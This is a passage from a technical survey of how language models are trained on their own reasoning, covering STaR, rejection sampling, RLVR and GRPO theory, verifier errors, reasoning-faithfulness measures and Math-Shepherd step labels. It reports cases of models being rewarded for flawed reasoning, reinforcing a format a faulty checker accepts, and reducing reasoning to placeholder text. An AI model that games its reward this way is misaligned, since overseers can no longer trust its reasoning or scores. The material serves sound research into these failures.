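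Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, proved a more optimistic result. In their simplest case, a solution has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, 36% of its solutions have both steps right and 16% have both wrong, so 31% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. That share falls to 17% after one round of training on the solutions with right answers, and to 4% after a second. The proof extends to longer solutions, provided that the model starts out better than chance at every step, or at chance on only one.

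These errors die out because the theory assumes that all wrong options at a step are equally likely, so the model can't learn a consistent wrong rule. Chang and colleagues also trained small models on tasks such as writing the numbers up to 7 in binary. The share of faulty solutions in the training set fell with each round, and accuracy rose faster than predicted because the models produced the most common steps even more often than they appeared in the training data. This helps when the most common step is correct, but would presumably reinforce the error if that step were wrong.

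### When the model sees the answer first

STaR's own examples show that filtering by final answer does little to remove bad reasoning once the model has the answer. In one example, the question is where a town's courthouse is likely to be. The model writes that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and concludes that the answer is the centre of town. This justification passes the filter because its final answer is correct.

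Lee, Lee and colleagues measured the effect on a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B, in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). The model wrote solutions to the same 935 mathematics problems in two ways, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that leads to it. The researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

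On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on justifications scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. The difference was close to zero on the easiest competition problems, and the researchers found no difference on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science.

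Most of the drop in score came from asking the model to argue towards a known answer, rather than from showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the trained copy scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it came within about a point of 95.1%. Many of the justifications stated the answer near the start, and the copy trained on them learned to do the same. It was also more likely to run out of space before it reached an answer. The justifications contain little of the searching that a solver has to do when the answer isn't yet known.

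This doesn't show that rationalization was a mistake in STaR. Zelikman and colleagues used it only for questions that the model had failed, which would otherwise have given no training examples, and their clearest gain on a question-answering task came on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J also had far more room to improve than Qwen3-8B. But Lee and colleagues describe the harmful solutions as plausible at every step, so checking the steps as well as the answer might still let many of them through.

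### Rejection sampling

Developers now usually call the first route rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They draw several solutions per problem, reject those that fail a check, and train a model on the rest, often in a single round. The model they train is sometimes different from the one that wrote the solutions. Drawing more solutions had backfired with GPT-J, but stronger models produce sound solutions more often.

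*Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the mathematics in an Indian engineering entrance exam, is a simple example. Its developers drew four solutions to each question and kept those with the right answer. They trained the model first on questions with four right answers, then on those with fewer. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the same kind of filtering after reinforcement learning, with combined training sets of around 800,000 examples. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) uses rationalization for open-ended tasks where a program cannot easily check the output.

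Some training pipelines also try to reduce lucky guesses. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, was trained on about a million solutions that had passed an answer check. Its developers favoured questions on which the model's solutions agreed. Agreement makes luck less likely, but solutions can also agree because they share a wrong rule, and this selection favours questions that are already easy for the model.

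### Do faulty steps in the training data matter?

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared an answer check, which looks only at the final answer, with a step check over five rounds. In each round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems. The answer check kept 78% of the first round's solutions. The step check also recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as negative numbers of people. It kept 52%, so it rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers.

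| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, unchecked | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and checked steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

For two rounds, the answer-checked and step-checked models scored about the same, with any difference within the one or two points that scores vary between runs. After that, the answer-checked model stopped improving while the step-checked model continued to improve.

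These figures also allow a test of the repeated-filtering calculation. If the solutions that passed the step check are sound and all others are not, c0 was about 0.55 in the first batch. One round of answer filtering should then have raised the sound share of right answers from 66% to 78%. Instead, the share that passed the step check stayed flat or fell slightly in the answer-checked model. Perhaps the faults that survive an answer check are mostly systematic, like the wrong rule in the three-group example, rather than random.

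Another possible reason is that the step check measures something other than soundness. It accepts a solution if 80% of the calculations it can parse are correct, and it accepts any arithmetic it cannot parse. It tracks quantities by matching words, so it can flag a legitimate change in a quantity as a contradiction, though Zhang audited 100 rejected solutions and estimated that few of the rejections were wrong. The model was also limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, which is short for a reasoning model, so part of the gain may come from learning to write shorter or tidier solutions.

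In several other experiments, faulty solutions did little harm. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems, then trained several models on either the 22,222 solutions with right answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the models trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. If training only on faulty solutions works nearly as well, a minority of them in a set filtered for right answers should hardly matter.

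Smaller or less direct tests support the same conclusion. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 solutions with wrong answers improved a model's reasoning about as much as 50 with right answers. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to build open training data, compared ways of filtering answers on sets of equal size. In mathematics, random selection worked better than every filter, and the project stopped filtering answers.

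Yu, Liang and colleagues say this is because most of their student models had not yet learned to reason at length, and a solution with a slip in it still shows how to break up a problem and keep going. The models did not simply memorise the errors. Training on wrong solutions raised the share of training problems that Qwen3-4B-Base answered correctly from 13.1% to 34.6%, and training on correct solutions raised it to 36.4%.

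This tolerance has limits. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B on a larger model's solutions, with a varying share deliberately filled with invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 12% before this training. It rose to 23% with ordinary right-answer solutions, but only to 18% when a quarter of the set was deliberately flawed and 14% when half was, and it fell to 8% when the whole set was. Ordinary wrong-answer solutions gave 19%, so they did much less damage than the deliberately flawed ones. They did more damage in Countdown, where the solver must combine given numbers to hit a target exactly. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% on that task with right-answer solutions and 16% with wrong-answer ones.

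The number of training rounds explains most of the apparent conflict with Zhang's result. The reassuring experiments train a student once, usually on a stronger model's solutions. After one round, Zhang's model trained on answer-checked solutions was also as good as the one trained on step-checked solutions, and even unchecked solutions had helped a little. The harm appeared when the model was trained repeatedly on its own output. This pattern comes from one model on one set of problems, so it needs to be replicated.

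Another weakness of the reassuring experiments is that they measure harm by final answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) could also check the steps. They used generated word problems that come with a record of which quantities each step needs. They trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. One model learned from solutions whose opening sentences, about a tenth of the total, were scrambled into nonsense. On problems with 23 operations, it got 60.1% of the answers right, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on clean solutions. But none of its solutions was valid, because each began with the same kind of nonsense.

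Training on valid solutions did not guarantee valid reasoning either. When the model trained this way answered correctly, its steps were invalid 0.5% of the time on 15-operation problems and 31.6% of the time on 23-operation problems. So a model can imitate its training set almost perfectly on familiar problems but much less well on the harder ones a developer would give it in the next round. These models have only 124 million parameters, so the percentages may not hold for large ones.

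### What the filter throws away

A filter on final answers also discards correct steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each step is right nine times out of ten, and any wrong step spoils the answer. Then 35% of solutions pass. Those that fail still contain 8.5 correct steps on average, so the filter removes 61% of the correct steps the model wrote.

Chandra and colleagues looked at ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers, all by Gemma-2-27B. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these four counts the ways to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. It correctly finds three choices that include both algebra and geometry. For algebra without geometry, the student needs two of the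 three remaining courses, but the model picks only one, and it makes the same mistake for geometry without algebra. The total of nine is still right because there are three ways to pick either one or two courses out of three. If the list had one more non-mathematics course, the same method would give 12 instead of 16.

The loss is greatest on hard problems, where few solutions pass. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 solutions did substantially better than one trained on only the 421 of them with right answers. Part of the gain may come from the larger set, but most of the solutions the filter removed were long attempts at difficult problems, which a model needs in its training data to learn when to keep trying. Yu, Liang and colleagues also found that adding 2,560 wrong-answer solutions to 512 right-answer ones raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, and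 that the benefit shrank as the number of right-answer solutions grew.

If none of the model's solutions to a problem reaches the correct answer, the problem drops out of the training set. For these problems, STaR gives the model the correct answer and has it generate reasoning that leads there. *Aryabhata* instead sets such problems aside for reinforcement learning, which can return to them as the model improves.

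*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) recovers the good steps from failed runs when training agents to fix software faults. The usual filter discards every run whose fix fails the tests. This method keeps those runs and uses a second language model to judge each step. The whole run is in the agent's context during training, but the agent learns to reproduce only the steps judged correct, so it can also learn how to recover from a mistake. Training on successful runs alone raised the share of faults fixed by 2.4%, and adding the failed runs in this form raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

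## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

STaR filters a model's solutions in separate rounds and trains the model only on those that pass. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) selects solutions in a similar way but over many small updates, and it usually trains the model on failures too. The model writes a batch of solutions, a program checks their final answers, and an update makes the solutions with right answers more probable and those with wrong answers less probable. The updated model then writes the next batch. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Interest in RLVR surged in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

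### One reward for every step

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several solutions to the same question. The advantage of a solution measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, two of which reach the right answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, and the update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and give the model nothing to learn from.

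In the false positive about Tom and Ruth, the wrong rule "father's daughter is brother" would get the same 1.73 as the correct rule that follows it. In the solution that ends with "aunt", the correct rule "father's daughter is sister" would get −0.58. A single solution is therefore weak evidence about any one of its steps. RLVR relies on averages over many solutions. The same step appears in many of them alongside different steps, and a good step should appear more often in the successful ones.

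### Which steps training strengthens

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out when this averaging succeeds. In their simplified language model, a solution has a fixed number of steps, and at each step the model chooses one of several operations, each a fixed rule for writing the next token. Training changes only how often the model chooses each operation at each step. This reflects experiments which suggest that reinforcement learning mainly selects among abilities a model already has. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the model learns only from solutions that pass.

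The direction of learning depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(accepted | step chosen) / P(accepted | step not chosen)

Before each choice, the model gives every option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The expected change in a step's score after one update is proportional to

P(step chosen | accepted) · (1 − P(step chosen)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign depends on the last. Training strengthens a step if ρ is above 1 and weakens it if ρ is below 1, because a model that learns from accepted solutions moves towards the choices that are more common in them than in its solutions overall. For example, if it chooses a step in 30% of all its solutions but in 40% of the accepted ones, the step becomes more frequent. By Bayes' rule, a step is more common in accepted solutions exactly when ρ exceeds 1. Penalising failed solutions,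 as GRPO does, changes the size of the update but not its expected direction.

Hypotheses-to-Theories calls the numerator of ρ a rule's confidence. Dividing it by the success rate of solutions without the rule makes the measure fairer to correct rules in long solutions. In the earlier calculation with nine companion rules, a correct rule had an expected confidence of only 0.22, too low for most thresholds. A wrong rule in its place had an expected confidence of 0.10, so the correct rule's ratio is 2.2 and training would strengthen it. With one companion rule the ratio is 8.2, so the signal is much clearer in short solutions.

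The ratio does not depend on whether a step is correct. On paths that continue to a shared relative, "father's daughter is brother" leads to the right answer as often as "father's daughter is sister". If those are the only two options, both have a ratio of 1, and training favors neither.

Barzilai and colleagues also proved that training reaches a model that almost always passes if the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every wrong operation has a ratio below 1, and both conditions still hold as the correct operations become more common. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps and in proportion to 1 + 1/α, and is larger if the correct steps are rare at the start.

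### Two wrong steps that pass half the time

A small example shows how training can go wrong. The question is a single digit, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two more digits. Writing 1 both times always passes, so that is the right procedure. Writing one of each always fails. Writing 2 both times passes only if the question was 1, which is half the time, because the two wrong steps then compensate for each other.

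Let p be the probability that the model makes the right choice at each step, independently of the other. If the first choice is right, the solution passes only if the second is right too, which has probability p. If the first choice is wrong, the second must also be wrong and the question must be 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the right choice is therefore

ρ = p / ((1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 − p)

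This is above 1 when p is above 1/3. The same calculation applies to the second step.

| p | Both steps right | Both wrong, but accepted | Ratio for the right step | Share of accepted solutions with the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 32% | 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 24.5% | 0.86 | 27% |
| 0.33 | 11% | 22% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 18% | 1.33 | 47% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.00 | 67% |

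If each round of training set the model's probability of choosing the right step to that step's frequency in the accepted solutions, a starting probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.47, 0.61, 0.83 and 0.98 over four rounds, while 0.30 would fall to 0.27, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.04. Real updates are smaller, but Barzilai and colleagues proved that they lead to the same two outcomes. A model that starts above 1/3 learns the right procedure and always passes, while one that starts below 1/3 settles on the wrong procedure and passes half the time. In their simulations, which used 256 solutions per update, the outcome also changed at 1/3.

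At 0.40, most accepted solutions are still wrong at both steps, but training makes the right step more common because it appears more often among accepted solutions than among all solutions. Below 1/3 the opposite happens. The more often the model makes the wrong second choice, the more often a right first choice leads to a wrong final answer, so training makes the right first choice even rarer.

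The trap depends on the model making its second choice without regard to its first. If the model could learn the two digits as a unit, the right pair would pass twice as often as the wrong pair, and each round of filtering would double its odds against the wrong one. Starting from p = 0.30, the right pair would overtake the wrong one after three rounds. Real language models read their earlier steps and can learn such combinations, so they may escape some traps of this kind. But they also use the same weights for every solution, so a habit learned in one affects the others. Barzilai and colleagues suggest that the example may explain why RLVR works much better on some starting models than on others. They leave open whether anyone can measure the ratio in a real model.

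### Advantages that shrink with length

Even if the correct steps have an advantage, it can be too small to be useful. The standard example is a parity problem. The model is given a string of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to find the product of some of them without knowing which. It goes through the string and decides whether to multiply in or skip each number.

Suppose the answer is the product of the first and third numbers. A model that uses only the first gets the right answer whenever the third is 1, which is half the time. Every other wrong selection is also right half the time, however close it is to the correct one. If the model begins by deciding at random, a right decision about one number helps only when the other d − 1 decisions are right as well. That has a probability of 1/2^(d−1), so

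P(accepted | right decision) = ½ · (1 + 1/2^(d−1))

P(accepted | wrong decision) = ½

and the ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1). This is 1.25 for three numbers, about 1.002 for ten and about 1.000002 for twenty. Training still favours the right decisions on average, but for a long string it would need an impractical number of solutions to detect the difference.

In the paper's other kind of problem, each wrong step leaves some chance λ of still reaching the right answer. These chances multiply, so two wrong steps with λ = 0.5 leave a 25% chance. The ratio for the correct step is then 1/λ however many other steps there are, so with λ = 0.5 it is 2 whether the solution has five steps or fifty. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning by language models resembles this case, because mistakes usually make a right answer less likely without ruling it out. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

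The formula also implies that the errors least likely to change the final answer would last longest. A mistake that makes the answer wrong nine times in ten has λ = 0.1, so the correct step has a ratio of 10. If the mistake makes the answer wrong only one time in ten, the ratio is 1.11. If it never affects the answer, the ratio is 1 and nothing corrects the mistake.

### When the checker is wrong too

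So far, the program checking the final answer has always been right. Real checkers make mistakes, and the ratio helps explain why some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose solutions with a certain step reach the right answer 50% of the time and solutions without it 25%, a ratio of 2. If the checker also accepts a random fifth of the wrong answers, the acceptance rates become 60% and 40%. The ratio drops to 1.5, so training still reinforces the step, but more slowly.

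Now suppose the checker accepts every answer in a certain format, and solutions in that format are right only 10% of the time. Their acceptance rate is 100%, so the ratio for choosing the format is 4 instead of 0.4, and training reinforces a format that usually gives wrong answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They found that when a checker systematically accepted wrong answers, the model could stop improving too early or its performance could collapse. Earlier analyses had mostly assumed random errors and concluded that these only slow training down.

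*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no method relying only on the information available in training can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted responses while preserving the correct ones. A solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong rule presents a similar difficulty, because it receives the same reward as a sound solution even when the answer checker is perfect.

### Does training make the reasoning sounder?

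Researchers disagree about what happens in practice. The dispute began with pass@N scores. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RLVR improves a model's score for a single attempt, but that with many attempts the original model catches up with the trained one and may overtake it. They concluded that RLVR adds no new reasoning and only makes the model find its existing solutions more often.

Wen, Liu and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that the original model's score includes many lucky answers. They proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct, complete reasoning.

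One of the lucky answers was to a problem about a rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is below BD² for every such rhombus. The original model treated the rhombus as a square, which would have corners at (±√120, ±√120) and give BD² = 960. But the model also placed a corner at (a/2, a/2) for a diagonal of length a, when each coordinate should have been a/(2√2). This second mistake halved the result to 480, which is the correct answer, though neither mistake alone would have produced it.

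Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged every solution three times. The researchers prompted it to look for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, then give a yes or no. They reported results under three standards, which required one, two or all three judgements to be favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

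On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model clearly led the original model in CoT-Pass@K for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the original model's training data was collected. The lead was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the original model could already solve the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

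The main weakness is the model used as a judge. Requiring three favourable judgements removes the judge's mistakes only if they vary between readings, and a model that misses an error once may miss it every time. Taşaltı and colleagues' test with altered numbers shows how much model judges can miss, though they may still detect a solution as thin as the one about the rhombus. But part of the trained model's lead could come from writing more complete solutions, which are easier to approve.

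### The limits of the argument for sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason to expect improvement. In the notation of the soundness formula, s is the share of sound solutions, and c1 and c0 are the chances that a sound and an unsound solution pass. With large groups, the average advantage under GRPO is

(1 − s)(c1 − c0)/σ for sound solutions

−s(c1 − c0)/σ for unsound solutions

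where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound solutions pass more often than unsound ones, the first is positive and the second negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound solutions keeps rising.

The averages are correct, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. In the example with two digits, the sound solution always passes and the unsound ones pass less often, so the condition holds for every p. But when p is below 1/3, training makes the sound solution rarer. Its advantage is positive, but the model also learns from accepted solutions with two wrong steps, which makes each right step less likely. The proof assumes that training can change the probability of a sound solution without such side effects.

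An average over all unsound solutions can also hide a wrong rule that often gives the right answer. In the earlier case, 10% of solutions are sound, 10% use a wrong rule that passes just as often, and 80% are guesses that are right 10% of the time. If the first two groups pass 95% of the time, the average advantage of unsound solutions is −0.17, which combines −0.38 for the guesses with 1.53 for the wrong rule, the same as for the sound solutions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned biases that happen to give right answers, and that training could reinforce them.

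Their own training run had mixed results. They followed the published DAPO recipe for over two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% on single attempts, below the 50% its developers reported. Among right answers, the share with approved reasoning rose from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps. But on the easier training questions, nearly all answers were right after 180 steps, while a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning.

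Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found no improvement in that second share. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used Qwen3-32B to judge its reasoning. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but around 30% of its right answers had flawed reasoning throughout training. This partly agrees with Wen and colleagues' findings. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, sound solutions rise from 28% to 42% of all solutions, but flawed solutions with right answers also rise, from 12% to 18%. One would expect both to rise under a reward that treats them alike.

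Ding and colleagues then tried giving flawed solutions the same penalty as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but more in the end. They describe flawed solutions as stepping stones, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem soundly can learn something useful from a partly correct attempt. Their final method gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed one with the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. While wrong answers dominate a group, the average reward is below 0, so a flawed solution has a positive advantage. Once right answers dominate, the average rises above 0 and training starts to discourage flawed solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained to locate errors, classifies solutions as sound or flawed. Like the rubric rewards for Qwen3-4B, this method does not rely on final answers alone.

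### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model may write sound reasoning without using it. Yu and colleagues investigated this with two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), comes from their experiment in which they cut the reasoning short. If the reasoning has T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k of them, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

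CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. Measured in bits, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. Suppose the answer's probability is 10% during the first half of the reasoning and 90% during the second. The divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% throughout, the CIR is 0.

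The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can get the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. The solution scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they differ. A solution that contains only "apply the formula for the orthocentre" scores 0 if the reader needs the question to know which triangle to use.

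Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. A model could score well on both with "Father's daughter is brother, and brother's mother is mother", even though the first step is false. The steps lead a reader clearly to "mother", and the model could depend on both to get there. A model that already has the answer before it writes a flawless proof would have a CIR of 0.

Yu and colleagues took their 40 puzzle tasks from the ReasoningGym collection and trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 20,000 examples of each. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. The measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. CIR rose, for instance, on Countdown, advanced geometry and a task about powers of numbers. In geometry, the trained model began to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. Accuracy also improved on a task that requires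 a series of changes to a matrix, but the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate matrices.

The most extreme case was Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. By the end of training, the model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

To find out whether the reasoning contributed anything, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This fits the theory. If the answer doesn't depend on a step, solutions with and without the step pass equally often, so the step's ratio is 1 and the reward can't improve it or stop it from degenerating.

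The results also depend on the choice of problems. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Wen and colleagues used problems of this kind, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. RLVR seems to improve a small model's reasoning only when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved in the model with 7 billion.

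They also found two remedies. The first is to show the model some good reasoning before RLVR begins. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to 0, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write explanations as if for a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning without the final answers.

| Explanations shown before RLVR | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
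| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from around 30% with no explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. In the main experiment too, tasks with higher CIR or SR before training tended to have higher scores afterwards. Barzilai and colleagues' example with two digits is an extreme case of this dependence on the starting point.

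The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Adding either one generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same, although the model learned more slowly at first. A model could get a high SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question and measured again. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers. It also rewards reasoning that the model uses and a reader can follow, whether or not the steps are true.

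### How much final answers could teach

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a lack of information in final answers is often not the cause of these failures. In their setting, each step earns a reward. A learner who sees only the total for each solution needs more data than one who sees every step's reward by at most a factor that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of steps.

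The idea resembles working out prices from shopping bills. If we know what was in each basket but see only the totals, one bill tells us little about the price of an apple. Enough bills for different baskets determine all the prices. Jia and colleagues likewise estimate a reward for every step by finding the values that best fit the recorded totals, and then train a model with these estimates. If the solutions have H steps, the part of the final error due to the estimates is at most proportional to

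H^(3/2) · √(C · log(R/δ) / n)

where n is the number of solutions, R the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is small if the recorded solutions include every choice that the new model might make, in every situation, reasonably often. To keep the error the same when the number of steps doubles, the learner needs at most eight times as many solutions.

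The estimates could in principle contain errors that cancel. If every basket held one apple and one orange, overpricing the apple by a dollar and underpricing the orange by a dollar would fit all the bills. Jia and colleagues proved that good coverage keeps such errors from causing serious trouble. When many different beginnings and endings share the same intermediate situation, large errors in one part would show up as variation in the totals.

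A polynomial factor can still greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage of roughly n/ln n for step checks, where n here is the number of steps. A learner with step labels needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. The theorem by Jia and colleagues allows for differences of this size.

The theorem also measures success by total reward, which it assumes is the sum of the rewards for each step. A final-answer check fits this description only if the last step receives the whole reward. The theorem then concerns how to reach right answers and does not guarantee that the steps will be sound, because a compensating error does not reduce the reward.

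Even for right answers, the theorem is about what could be learned from the data, while Barzilai and colleagues studied what a particular training method learns. In the parity problem, for example, 20 numbers give about a million possible selections, and each question with a known answer excludes about half of the wrong ones. Thirty random questions would therefore almost certainly leave only the correct selection, and a program could find it with ordinary algebra. RLVR has to find it by trial and error, with an initial ratio of 1.000002. In the example with two digits, a learner who compared the success rates of the pairs would soon see that the right one always passes. RLVR can miss this because it tries the right pair less and less often. Jia and colleagues themselves suggest that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the limitations of algorithms.

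Language models also face a coverage problem. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so information from one game is useful in others. A language model's situation includes all the text it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never return to the same situation. In their analysis of a related training method, Jia and colleagues note that the coverage condition then requires data on whole solutions, and that the amount needed can grow exponentially with solution length.

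Their theorem assumes a fixed collection of solutions, whereas RLVR generates new ones during training. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found an algorithm with a similar guarantee for that setting, under conditions on coverage and on the functions available to the learner. They also constructed an exception with only two steps, in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner that receives the reward for each step needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with d², while one that receives only the total needs exponentially many.

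## Step labels inferred from final answers: Math-Shepherd

RLVR gives every step of a solution the same reward, so it takes many solutions to tell which steps helped. A more direct way to test a single step is to stop the solution after that step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this test to label steps automatically, because paying people to judge each step was too expensive. Its language models are now out of date, but many later projects copied the method.

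### How a step gets its label

A second model, the completer, receives the question and the solution up to and including the step. It writes N different endings, and a program compares the final answer of each with the answer key. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

hard label = 1 if at least one ending is right, otherwise 0

soft label = number of right endings / N

The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times. Wang, Li and colleagues similarly define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

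The researchers collected about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and labelled each step using eight endings. They then trained another model, called a process reward model or step scorer, to predict a step's hard label from the question and the text so far. Once trained, it needs neither endings nor an answer key. The researchers scored a whole solution by its lowest step score.

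Writing new endings prevents some false negatives. A correct step in a solution that later goes wrong can still get a good label if the completer avoids the later mistake at least once.

### What the step scorer achieved

Wang, Li and colleagues used the scorer to pick the best of 256 solutions and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. They compared it with a scorer that gives each solution a single mark and learns only from whether the final answer is right.

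| Model and use | Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-67B, picking from 256 solutions | Most common answer | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| | Whole-solution scorer | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| | Step scorer | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | Before training | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| | Whole-solution scorer | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| | Step scorer | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The step scorer did better in every comparison, though only by one or two points. After Mistral was trained with reinforcement learning, using the scorer to pick its MATH solutions worked less well than a majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%), probably because the scorer was no longer good enough to judge the improved model's solutions. All these figures measure final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the scorer rates individual steps correctly.

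### A promising step can be wrong

The label estimates how likely the completer is to succeed from a given step. Two invented cases with eight endings show how this differs from whether the step is correct.

In the first, a shop has 14 boxes of 12 pens and 30 loose pens, and the question is how many pens it has. The solver writes that 14 × 12 is 158 instead of 168. In five endings the completer corrects the mistake and answers 198. In the other three it keeps the 158 and answers 188. The false step gets a soft label of 5/8 and a hard label of 1.

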